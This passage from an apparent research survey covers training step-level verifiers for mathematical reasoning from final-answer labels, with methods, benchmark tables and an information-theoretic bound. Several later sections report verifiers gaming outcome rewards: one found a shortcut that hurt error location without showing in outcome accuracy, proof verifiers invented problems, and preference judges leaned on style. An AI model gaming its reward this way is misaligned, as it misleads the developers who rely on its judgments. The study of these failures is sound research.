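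PQM uses a ranking loss, which trains the verifier to put the steps in the right order instead of matching a separate target for each one. This should make the difficulty of the problem matter less, because a sound step on a hard problem may have a low success probability but only has to score higher than the faulty steps it is compared with. The results fit this explanation, since PQM did worse than Math-Shepherd on GSM8K but roughly twice as well or better on the two hardest subsets. But PQM still needs an estimate of where the first error is, and a wrong estimate trains the verifier on the wrong order. The softmax-weighted method of Jia and colleagues, which needs no rollouts, averaged 40.2 in the same comparison.

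Another approach keeps the noisy scores but changes how they are combined. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) introduce MiPS, which labels each step with the share of rollouts from it that succeed. Correct steps can score too low when the model completing the solution makes mistakes, so they recommend combining step scores in ways that give more weight to high scores than to low ones. On GSM8K, with one 7-billion-parameter model, ranking solutions by their highest step score gave 72.4% accuracy, while ranking them by their lowest gave 70.1%. Using the highest score helps with choosing answers but not with locating errors, because that score can come from a step before the mistake.

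*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to correct the labels themselves in two stages. The first, described earlier, discounts rollouts that succeeded only by revising the step in question. In one example, a solution claims that 481 is prime, although it is 13 × 37. A verifier trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6. This correction raised the average F1 across ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

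The second stage, noise-aware training, replaces a label with the verifier's own prediction when the two differ by more than a threshold, then trains the verifier again. With a threshold of 0.3, a step labelled 0 that the verifier scores at 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8. Three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 raised the average F1 to 57.4.

This can work when mistakes in the labels are scattered, because the verifier learns from the correct labels on similar steps. It is less likely to fix mistakes that follow a pattern. If nearly all sound steps of a certain kind are labeled 0 because the completer can't finish those problems, the verifier learns to predict 0 for them too, so its predictions match the wrong labels. On OlympiadBench, the two stages together raised the share of errors the verifier located from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of error-free traces it passed hardly changed,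 from 60.1% to 60.5%, so it still rejected about two in five.

Zhang and colleagues instead discard doubtful traces, using a consensus filter that keeps a trace only if the sampled labels and a language model's judgments agree on where the error is. About 40% of the 860,000 traces passed. A verifier trained on the remaining traces did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments. In this experiment, adding outcome information to the judgments therefore reduced the training data needed but did not clearly improve accuracy.

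The filter also affected how hard and soft labels compared. The Math-Shepherd team had found little difference between them, while Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better for classifying steps, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterwards. They argue that soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, which blurs the distinction the verifier is supposed to learn.

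On a larger collection, the filter kept about 1.5 million of 3 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on these examples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when prompted directly. The sampled labels may have helped by removing some of the judge's mistakes, but the verifier also started from a model specialised in mathematics.

Outcome labels may explain only part of the success of repairs that use a language model as a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a step verifier without outcome labels or human step labels. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks into traces and used a language model's probabilities for those marks to score possible positions of the first error, evaluating several traces together. The verifier trained on these scores located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language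 model did when scoring each trace separately.

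## Controlled training with the step labels withheld

Traces with known step labels allow a more direct test of recovery. An experimenter can reduce the labels to one bit per trace, train a verifier on those bits, and compare its step scores with the withheld step labels. The experimenter also chooses what the bit means, and so can separate the difficulty of locating errors from the problem of misleading labels on traces that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Ordinary outcome data mix these two problems.

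### One clean bit per trace

Jia and colleagues, who proposed softmax-weighted pooling, ran such an experiment on the human labels in PRM800K. They labeled each trace flawed if it contained any error and sound otherwise, then discarded the positions of the errors. The balanced set had 30,000 traces, half of them flawed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these trace-level labels in one pass over the data, with the temperature α set to 0.2.

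The verifier reached a ProcessBench F1 of 78.1 on GSM8K, 69.2 on MATH, 57.2 on OlympiadBench and 52.8 on Omni-MATH, averaging 64.3. As an upper bound, Jia and colleagues also trained the same model on all the step labels, and the one-bit verifier closely matched its performance. Mean, embedding, attention and conjunctive pooling all did worse when trained on the same one-bit labels.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a verifier can learn to locate errors from labels that don't show where they are. The experiment withheld up to 3.3 bits of information about where the errors were for each flawed ten-step trace, or up to about 50,000 bits in total, and the verifier did almost as well without them. It also scored far above AutoPSV (45.3) and the implicit method (41.5), both tested with a Qwen model of the same size.

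The pretrained model probably supplied much of the information the labels left out. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 47.5 when Fan and colleagues simply prompted it to find errors. A network that already represents whether a step follows from the previous one only has to learn that this feature predicts the label. Training on the same 30,000 bits might work much less well in a subject the base model handles poorly.

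An example from Jia and colleagues shows how a clean bit differs from a final-answer check. The problem is to find the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The trace factorises 84 correctly, but step 3 uses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which are not distinct, and step 4 adds them to get 14. The verifier's estimated probabilities of an error in the four prefixes are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94, with the sharp rise at step 3, where the mistake occurs. A final-answer check would label the trace correct, because 14 happens to be the right answer. The distinct integers 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14.

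This is a single example chosen for display, but it is the kind of case that can show whether a verifier tracks validity or success. In the other example, a trace multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The error score jumps from 0.07 to 0.99 at the faulty step, but the final answer is wrong too, so a verifier that tracked success probability could have behaved the same way.

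Clean bits take about as much work to collect as step labels, because a person has to read the steps either way. The experiment therefore tests whether the learning method can locate errors, but doesn't reduce annotation work.

### Beyond mathematics

Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-Pro-CoT, a collection of step-labeled traces for questions from 14 domains, including law, health and psychology. They trained on 67,337 traces, again labeling each trace only by whether it contained an error, and tested on 8,360 others.

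| Training labels | Errors located | Error-free traces passed | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All step labels | 77.1% | 36.4% | 49.5 |
| One bit per trace | 75.6% | 33.1% | 46.0 |

The one-bit verifier's F1 score was 93% of the step-supervised verifier's. But both rejected about two-thirds of the error-free traces, so the small gap is better evidence of how the two kinds of label compare than of how good either verifier is.

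The experiment also leaves out the main difficulty with multiple-choice questions like these, which is that a trace can reach the right option after bad reasoning. A final-answer label would mark such a trace correct, but the bits came from step labels, so it still counted as flawed.

### Adding misleading labels

In a further experiment, Jia and colleagues put some of these misleading labels back. They took the 30,000 PRM800K traces and replaced a share of the sound ones with traces that contained errors, but kept the label "correct".

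| Sound traces replaced | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 78.1 | 69.2 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| 5% | 72.8 | 69.8 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| 10% | 76.4 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| 15% | 74.6 | 69.2 | 55.4 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 73.8 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 62.0 |

The average score fell only slightly, even though the consistency theorems no longer hold once flawed traces are labeled "correct". The first 5% of replacements lowered the score by 1.9 points, and the next 15% lowered it by only another half point. The average was higher at 15% than at 5%, so some of the differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

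The highest noise level is realistic for moderately difficult problems, such as those in the MATH part of ProcessBench, but it is far below the level on Omni-MATH, where 51.8% of traces with correct answers are flawed.

The kind of label noise matters as well as the amount. The replacement traces had to contain an error, but it could be of any kind, whereas real final-answer labels are consistently wrong on particular kinds of error, such as assuming the symmetric case without proof. The experiment shows tolerance of scattered wrong labels, which is easier to achieve than tolerance of systematic ones.

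### Training on real final-answer labels

For their main results, Jia and colleagues used ordinary final-answer labels on the 445,000 traces in the Math-Shepherd data set. The average F1 was much lower.

| Meaning of the bit | Training traces | Base model | α | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any human-marked error | 30,000, PRM800K | Qwen, 4 billion | 0.2 | 64.3 |
| Any annotated error | 67,337, MMLU-Pro-CoT | Qwen, 4 billion | 0.03 | 46.0 |
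| Wrong final answer | 445,000, Math-Shepherd | Qwen mathematics model, 7 billion | 1 | 40.2 |
| Wrong final answer | 445,000, Math-Shepherd | Llama, 3 billion | 1 | 37.6 |

The MMLU-Pro-CoT score comes from that collection's own test set and the others from ProcessBench.

These verifiers still learned something about steps from final-answer labels. Training on outcomes doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score from the 19.9 it gets when prompted to act as a critic. On the same data, the implicit method scored 32.5 with the Qwen model and 30.9 with the Llama model.

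Most of the shortfall came from missed errors on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter verifier passed 84.6% of the error-free traces but located only 11.3% of the errors. If it had learned success probability and marked down valid work because the problem was hard, it would be expected to reject many error-free traces instead. Math-Shepherd's traces may contain cruder mistakes than Olympiad solutions do, which could explain the missed errors. The smaller Llama verifier located 20.7% of the errors and passed 50.6% of the error-free traces, which gave it a better F1 on this subset, 29.4 against 19.9. Much of this difference may come from how readily each model flags a step.

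The 24-point gap between 64.3 and 40.2 probably reflects more than the switch from clean labels to final answers. The two runs also differ in the base model, the traces, the temperature and the learning rate, and several results suggest that these differences matter a lot.

Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K's human step labels, and it scored 56.5. It also started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the two teams' results agree closely where they overlap, at 28.9 and 27.8 for training on Math-Shepherd's step labels. So a 7-billion-parameter model with full human step labels scored about eight points lower than the newer 4-billion-parameter model with one bit per trace. About a third of the 24-point gap therefore remains even when the older model has the better labels.

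*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) lists a version of the implicit method, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that scores 43.2 after training on a different set of traces. This is almost 11 points more than the same method scored in the Math-Shepherd comparison, although both versions learned from final-answer labels.

The noise experiment supports the same conclusion, since mislabelling a fifth of the sound traces lowered the result by only 2.4 points. On MATH problems, the two kinds of bit may also rarely differ. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions, and found that the validity of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer almost always agreed. The human annotations in ProcessBench show considerably more disagreement, so probably either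 Gemini was lenient or the solutions were easier to assess.

None of this shows that final-answer labels are nearly as good as clean ones. Measuring the difference would require training one model twice on the same traces, once with the one-bit human labels and once with the one-bit final-answer labels, and comparing how well the two versions locate errors. Lightman and colleagues came close by comparing three kinds of label, but they used ordinary outcome training and measured only how well the verifiers chose solutions.

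### A verifier that targets success probability

Nikulkov's own method, by contrast, openly aims to estimate the expected outcome. An ordinary reward model learns only from its score at the end of a response. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training loss, one for the squared difference between each earlier score and the final one, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Minimising the first penalty makes the score of a prefix equal to the average final score of the responses that continue it. Nikulkov notes that this average describes the expected outcome, not the prefix's intrinsic quality.

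With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and final-answer labels, this method averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 43.2 of the implicit method on the same data. A 72-billion-parameter verifier trained with step labels scored 78.3. Softmax-weighted pooling reached only 40.2 on Math-Shepherd, but the model and data were different, so comparing that score with the 44.9 is nearly worthless. Published results on real final-answer labels therefore don't yet establish that a loss aimed at validity locates errors better than one aimed at success. The best evidence that it does comes from Jia and colleagues' experiments, where softmax-weighted pooling beat the implicit method by about seven points with each base model.

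### Collapse under max pooling

With max pooling, the verifier's error scores stayed near zero until the last step, and its F1 rose and then fell during training.

This happens because of which scores each update changes. Suppose a trace has ten prefixes, the first error is at step 7, and prefixes 7 to 10 have error scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Under max pooling, only the highest score affects the loss, so training raises only the last prefix's score. Once that score approaches 1, further training on the trace has almost no effect. Training on a correct trace lowers its highest prefix score, which can belong to an early prefix. Training therefore lowers the scores of early prefixes fairly often and rarely raises them.

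F1 probably rises at first because the features a network learns for detecting an error at the end of a trace also detect it in the middle. With more training, the network can learn to tell complete traces from incomplete ones and give high scores only to complete ones. Its predictions for whole traces may keep improving while it gets worse at locating errors, so someone who monitored only the outcome labels would not notice the decline.

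Softmax weighting spreads the update across the prefixes. Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they compute the update, so the loss pushes each score up in proportion to its weight. At α = 0.2, the last prefix in this example has about 2.1 times the weight of the prefix ending at step 7. At α = 0.03 the ratio would be 148, which is close to max pooling, so it is surprising that this temperature worked best on MMLU-Pro-CoT. Perhaps the scores start out so close together that even a low temperature spreads the early updates across prefixes. If two scores differ by 0.02, the ratio of their weights at α = 0.03 is only 1.9.

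Nikulkov's baselines show a similar failure in models that judge general responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained only on its final score picked the preferred of two responses 92.6% of the time at the end of the responses, but 51.1% of the time halfway through, barely better than chance. With the two added penalties, halfway accuracy rose to 84.7% and final accuracy hardly changed. These figures measure agreement with preferences between responses, not the validity of steps, but they confirm that training only on the final score does not guarantee that earlier scores are accurate.

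Other ways of handling uncertain steps also have trivial solutions. *FreePRM* (2025) gives every step a provisional label based on the final outcome and lets the verifier divide its prediction among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for steps whose correctness the outcome doesn't settle. A verifier could satisfy this objective without judging any step by putting everything in the buffer. The method therefore randomizes the use of the buffer during training, so that the verifier can't always rely on it.

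### Hidden step supervision

Jia and colleagues did not train on step labels in any of these experiments, but they used step labels to choose the temperature. For the Math-Shepherd runs, they tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. For MMLU-Pro-CoT, they used a development set of 8,401 traces with step labels. On the PRM800K bits, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best ProcessBench average, and lower and higher values gave worse results.

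The best temperatures were 1, 0.03 and 0.2, a 33-fold range. On the Math-Shepherd data, a higher temperature made the verifier more likely to flag steps, which lowered F1 on GSM8K and raised it on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A developer with only final answers would not know which temperature in this range to try first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out outcome-labelled data could not have guided the choice, because it does not show where the errors are.

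Choosing one of 20 settings conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, compared with tens of thousands in a set of step labels. But several ways of scoring the steps may fit the outcome labels about equally well, and a few bits can be enough to pick out the right one.

The choice of temperature also didn't produce the whole advantage over other methods. Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 with the Qwen model and used the same value with the Llama model, where softmax-weighted pooling still led the next-best method by 6.7 points. The lead was narrower with the Qwen model. Without the MATH subset used for tuning, softmax-weighted pooling averaged 37.3 there, against 36.2 for PQM, the ranking method based on sampled step labels. PQM and several other baselines also needed step labels from that subset to set their cut-offs.

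Research on AI agents uses step labels in the same way. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents SOAP, a method that looks for the decisive error in an agent's failed run. SOAP does not train on step labels, but its developers choose its configuration using the step labels from a validation set of 20% of the runs. As an alternative, they also tested a simple classifier trained on those labels, with a language model's internal activations as features.

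| Language model | Use of the step labels | Step accuracy on four test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 9 billion | Choose SOAP's configuration | 47.6%, 34.5%, 35.7%, 23.2% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | Train the classifier | 43.9%, 20.7%, 18.6%, 17.4% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | Choose SOAP's configuration | 45.5%, 28.7%, 42.6%, 30.4% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | Train the classifier | 35.5%, 19.5%, 20.9%, 20.3% |

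When step labels are scarce, using them to choose a configuration can work better than training on them. The classifier was a weak baseline because it had to fit 4,096 features to a small number of runs. The comparison still shows that a method that isn't trained on step labels can depend on them to choose its configuration.

### A few step labels and many outcomes

Some researchers make this dependence explicit. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fifth of PRM800K's step labels together with a larger number of outcome labels. For each step, the model predicts a break probability *b*, the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound, and a repair probability *r*, the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. If *gₜ* is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step *t*, then

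*gₜ* = *gₜ₋₁*(1 − *bₜ*) + (1 − *gₜ₋₁*)*rₜ*.

Suppose the pencil trace is sound with probability 1 after step 2, and the wrong division has a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the reasoning is sound then falls to 0.1. If the next step corrects the division, with a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of a new error, that probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Validity in this sense can return after a mistake, unlike the prefix validity defined earlier.

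Step labels train *gₜ* wherever they exist, and an outcome label trains only its final value. The paper's formula for the resulting updates shows why the two kinds of label work well together. When repairs are impossible, a wrong answer raises the log-odds of a break at each step in proportion to that step's current break probability. The increase is three times as large for a step with a break probability of 0.3 as for one with 0.1. Outcome labels therefore reinforce the verifier's existing estimates of where the breaks are, and step labels make those estimates more likely to be right.

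The resulting verifier beat an established step-supervised one by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% when providing rewards for reinforcement learning. These gains don't show what outcome labels achieve alone, because training also used the human step labels, and a language model had judged and filtered the solutions in the outcome data, partly to remove cases where a right answer and sound reasoning didn't occur together.

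### Synthetic tasks

In a synthetic task, such as evaluating a long arithmetic expression, a program can check every step exactly. It can also control how often solutions with errors still reach the right answer, or make a harmless step always appear beside a faulty one, as in the radian conversion example. Experiments on natural solutions can't vary these conditions one at a time.

Results on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary mathematics, though. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) predicts errors from the structure of a language model's internal computation. It measures transfer between tasks, although it does not test outcome-only training. A verifier trained on synthetic arithmetic had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on that task, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative method. The same verifier reached only 0.62 on synthetic Boolean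 logic and 0.57 on the word problems in GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance. Training on all three tasks together kept the arithmetic score at 0.91, so one verifier could learn several kinds of error if it had examples of each. Success at recovering step labels in synthetic arithmetic would so far be weak evidence about word problems, even though both consist largely of calculation.

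## Verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging

The outcome-trained verifiers described so far read a trace and output scores directly. A language model can instead work through the trace in writing before giving a verdict. Fan and colleagues train models to do this with Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). Their verifiers locate errors far better than earlier ones trained on final-answer labels.

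The model receives a prompt containing a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It must reason about the solution, label every step 1 or 0, and then predict whether the final answer is right. The prompt defines a step as valid if it is correct given the steps before it, and any later step that relies on a wrong one also gets a 0. This definition of a step label is information that outcome labels don't contain. The reward is 1 if the prediction about the final answer matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

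Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each trace. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight responses to the pencil trace conclude that the answer is wrong, those six have an advantage of 0.25 and the other two have −0.75. Training then makes every token, including those in the reasoning and the step labels, more likely in the six responses and less likely in the other two.

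A response that works out that 42 ÷ 6 is 7 should reach the right verdict more often than one that skims the solution, so training should favour careful checking. But when the final answer is wrong, a response that reaches that verdict by wrongly objecting to step 2 gets the same reward. As with softmax-weighted pooling, only traces with right answers discourage invented errors, because on those traces an invented error usually leads to the wrong verdict.

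### Results on ProcessBench

Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on 3,200 traces for MATH problems, in one pass of 100 updates. The "thinking" model had already learned to write long reasoning before answering, while the "instruct" model had learned to follow instructions more directly. The table gives F1 scores.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
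| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct, prompted | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Instruct, after TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Thinking, prompted | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Thinking, after TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
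| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

With the same instruct model, AutoPSV and the implicit method scored below 46 even with 197,000 traces. The trained thinking model also beat two much larger proprietary models, but not o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Its lead over the newer models may be due to differences in how much each model reasoned before answering.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the instruct verifier's responses to 60 of these traces. The verifier located the first error in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

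The gains do not come from a general improvement in mathematics. TIPS left the instruct model's accuracy on AIME 2026 problems at 53.3%. As a control, Fan and colleagues trained the same model to solve problems, again rewarding right answers. Its AIME accuracy rose to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

Getting better at locating errors again did little to help the thinking model choose solutions. After TIPS, its F1 score rose by nearly 25 points, but its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

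### With and without the written reasoning

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues told the instruct model to output its labels without any reasoning. The table compares the two prompts after the first pass over the training data.

| | With reasoning | Labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Change in F1 | +13.9 | +0.7 |
| Change in outcome accuracy | +17.6 | −5.6 |
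| Average response length, in tokens | 1,829 | 48 |

Writing out the reasoning was worth 16.3 points before any training, more than TIPS then added.

The model gave nearly the same short response each time. When every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Other training losses don't need varied responses, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome labels are useless to a verifier that writes no reasoning. Softmax-weighted pooling, which involves no writing, reached 64.3 when its one-bit labels recorded whether a trace contained an error.

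### Agent tasks and a failed run

Fan and colleagues also trained verifiers on 2,905 records of AI agents searching for information, calling software tools and serving simulated customers. They then measured how often the verifiers located the first error in new records.

| Model | Before | After TIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct, 4 billion | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 43.7% | 49.1% |
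| Thinking, 8 billion | 41.5% | 46.0% |

These gains are smaller and less even than in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but by only 0.3 points on average across the other three sets. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence. The record may then contain no clearly wrong step, so the failure gives little information about any particular step.

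In one of the mathematics runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts on final answers quickly became more accurate, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A counterpart that had been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues suspect that the first model found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without working out why.

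In three other runs, outcome accuracy and step accuracy rose together, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. The failed run shows that the two accuracies can diverge, and a developer without step labels would not notice. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which they report limited the damage in their experiments.

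### An information bound

Fan and colleagues use information theory to explain why rewarding verdicts should improve step judgments. Let *D* be the outcome label, **Y** the true step labels and *Z* the written reasoning. *R* is the model's internal representation of the problem and trace before it starts writing. *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains once *R* is known. *I*(*Z*; *D* | *R*) is the amount by which reading *Z* reduces that uncertainty:

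*I*(*Z*; *D* | *R*) = *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*(*D* | *R*, *Z*).

*R* and *Z* together determine the model's verdict. If the verdict is wrong with probability *P*, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that remains about *D* to *h*(*P*), the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability *P*. So

*I*(*Z*; *D* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *h*(*P*).

To get from the outcome to the steps, the proof expands the information that *Z* gives about **Y** and *D* together in two different orders. Setting the two expansions equal gives

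*I*(*Z*; **Y** | *R*) = *I*(*Z*; *D* | *R*) + *I*(*Z*; **Y** | *D*, *R*) − *I*(*Z*; *D* | **Y**, *R*).

The middle term on the right cannot be negative, and the last term is at most *H*(*D* | **Y**, *R*), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Therefore

*I*(*Z*; **Y** | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *h*(*P*) − *H*(*D* | **Y**, *R*).

The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at first sight, the verdicts are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. Suppose half the traces are wrong, *R* doesn't help predict which ones, the step labels determine the outcome, and the verdict is right 90% of the time. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the step labels.

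However, the outcome is a single bit, so the bound can never guarantee more than one bit about the steps, and locating errors takes more. If half of ten-step traces contain an error, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step, finding out whether a trace has an error takes one bit. Finding the first error's position takes another 3.32 bits in half the cases, so the average total is 1 + 0.5 × 3.32 = 2.66 bits. Reasoning that consisted only of the word "right" or "wrong" would satisfy the bound in full if it were always accurate, but it wouldn't locate any errors.

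The trained verifiers do better than this guarantee. If a verifier is right on 77.7% of the flawed ten-step traces and 77.7% of the error-free ones, its F1 score is 77.7. Fano's inequality then implies that its labels contain at least 1.15 bits of information about whether a trace has an error and where. The guarantee is consistent with that result but cannot explain it.

Right answers reached through faulty steps weaken the bound further. In the MATH part of ProcessBench, knowing whether a trace contains an error leaves about 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. If the error's position and *R* do not reduce this further, the bound guarantees only 0.16 bits for a verifier whose verdicts are 90% accurate. On Omni-MATH, the remaining uncertainty is 0.70 bits, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

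The definition of *R* raises a more basic problem. If *R* preserves the full text of the problem and the trace, it already determines whether the answer is right, so *H*(*D* | *R*) is zero and the bound is vacuous. Fan and colleagues assume it is positive because a single pass through the network may not be enough to work out the outcome. But entropy measures whether information is present, not how much computation it takes to extract it. An argument about limited computation would need a different measure and a new proof.

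The bound also applies to reasoning about one trace, not to what a model can learn from many. The theorems on multiple instance learning show that many outcome labels together can determine where errors are, even though each label is a single bit. But learning from outcome labels probably doesn't explain most of the performance here, because the instruct model already scored 63.8 before it saw any of the 3,200 labels. Its ability to locate errors must have come mostly from earlier training.

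### What a model can do without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained an unsupervised verifier on the traces in PRM800K, without step labels or final-answer checks. The whole training signal came from the probabilities of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the verifier gives an idea of how much a language model contributes by itself.

To score a possible position for the first error, the researchers put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step in question. They add the logarithms of the model's probabilities for these signs, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model's probabilities for a plus sign after the four steps of the pencil trace are 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40.

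| Possible first error | Product of probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.60 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.15 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.10 |

The score correctly favours step 3. Gadetsky and colleagues then put about 13 traces into one sequence, so that the signs on earlier traces act as examples for later ones. They train a verifier to choose positions with a high joint score.

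The joint score also has trivial solutions. If the verifier predicts an error at step 1 for every trace in the sequence, or no error for any of them, the pattern makes the next signs easy to predict. Training therefore penalises sets of predictions in which more than about three-quarters are of these kinds.

The resulting verifier had an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when the same model scored each trace separately. Its score is slightly higher than those AutoPSV and the implicit method achieved with 197,000 outcome labels, although those methods started from a smaller model. Since a verifier can score this well without any outcome labels, such scores are weak evidence that outcome labels teach a model to judge steps.

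The Qwen model's developers had trained it to follow instructions after pretraining. Gadetsky and colleagues state that this later training used no step-correctness labels, but it could have included rewards for right answers. Their result therefore shows what a finished model can do without new labels, but it doesn't isolate what the model learned from ordinary text.

### Other verifiers rewarded for their verdicts

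*RL Tango* (2025) is an earlier method that uses outcomes to train a verifier that writes out its reasoning. It alternates between training one model to solve problems and training a second to judge the solutions. The verifier gets a reward for a correct final verdict and a smaller one for format, which includes justifying every step. Trained from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the verifier averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 32.6 when prompted.

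At first, most of the solver's answers were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. The team prevented this by weighting right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

The team also tested the method on a task where a program could check every step, which was to take the last letter of each word in a list and join the letters together. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier got better at judging the steps, even though its reward depended only on the final verdict and the format. This is direct evidence that outcome training can improve step judgment, but the task unusually favours the method, because one wrong letter normally makes the final answer wrong. When the team stopped training the solver, the verifier soon stopped improving much, presumably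 because it no longer saw new kinds of solution.

Proof verifiers show more clearly that accurate verdicts don't guarantee sound reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the problems in a proof and score it, with a reward based on how close the score came to an expert's. They note that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the problems, so they added a second verifier to check whether the listed problems were real. The average quality of the analyses, as judged by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Most of the analyses must already have been reasonable, but the accuracy of the scores could not have revealed the improvement.

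The strongest evidence that outcome training can make written reasoning worse comes from models that judge which of two responses is better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of human annotators' reasons that a model's list of reasons matches. Training on preference labels alone lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21 on a general test set and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for matching human reasons reversed the decline, and the outcome reward during training was nearly the same as with preference labels alone.

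Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern when models compared responses on individual criteria before choosing one. Outcome-only training raised the accuracy of the final choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. In both studies, language models matched the verifiers' reasons against human reasons, and a verifier may have good reasons that no annotator mentioned. That would affect the absolute scores more than the declines.

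*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes such failures to the small number of possible verdicts. A judge that picks between two responses can easily be right by luck, and 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique. But TIPS verifiers also have only two possible verdicts, and their step judgments improved. The difference is probably that preference judges have better shortcuts available. Length and style can help predict which response people prefer, whereas checking the steps is often the surest way to tell whether a mathematical solution is right.

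Prompted models can also give the right verdict on a mathematical proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 university-level proofs annotated by experts. A lenient score counted only the verdict, while a strict one also required the model to locate and explain the errors.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Strict F1 |
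| --- | --- | --- | --- |
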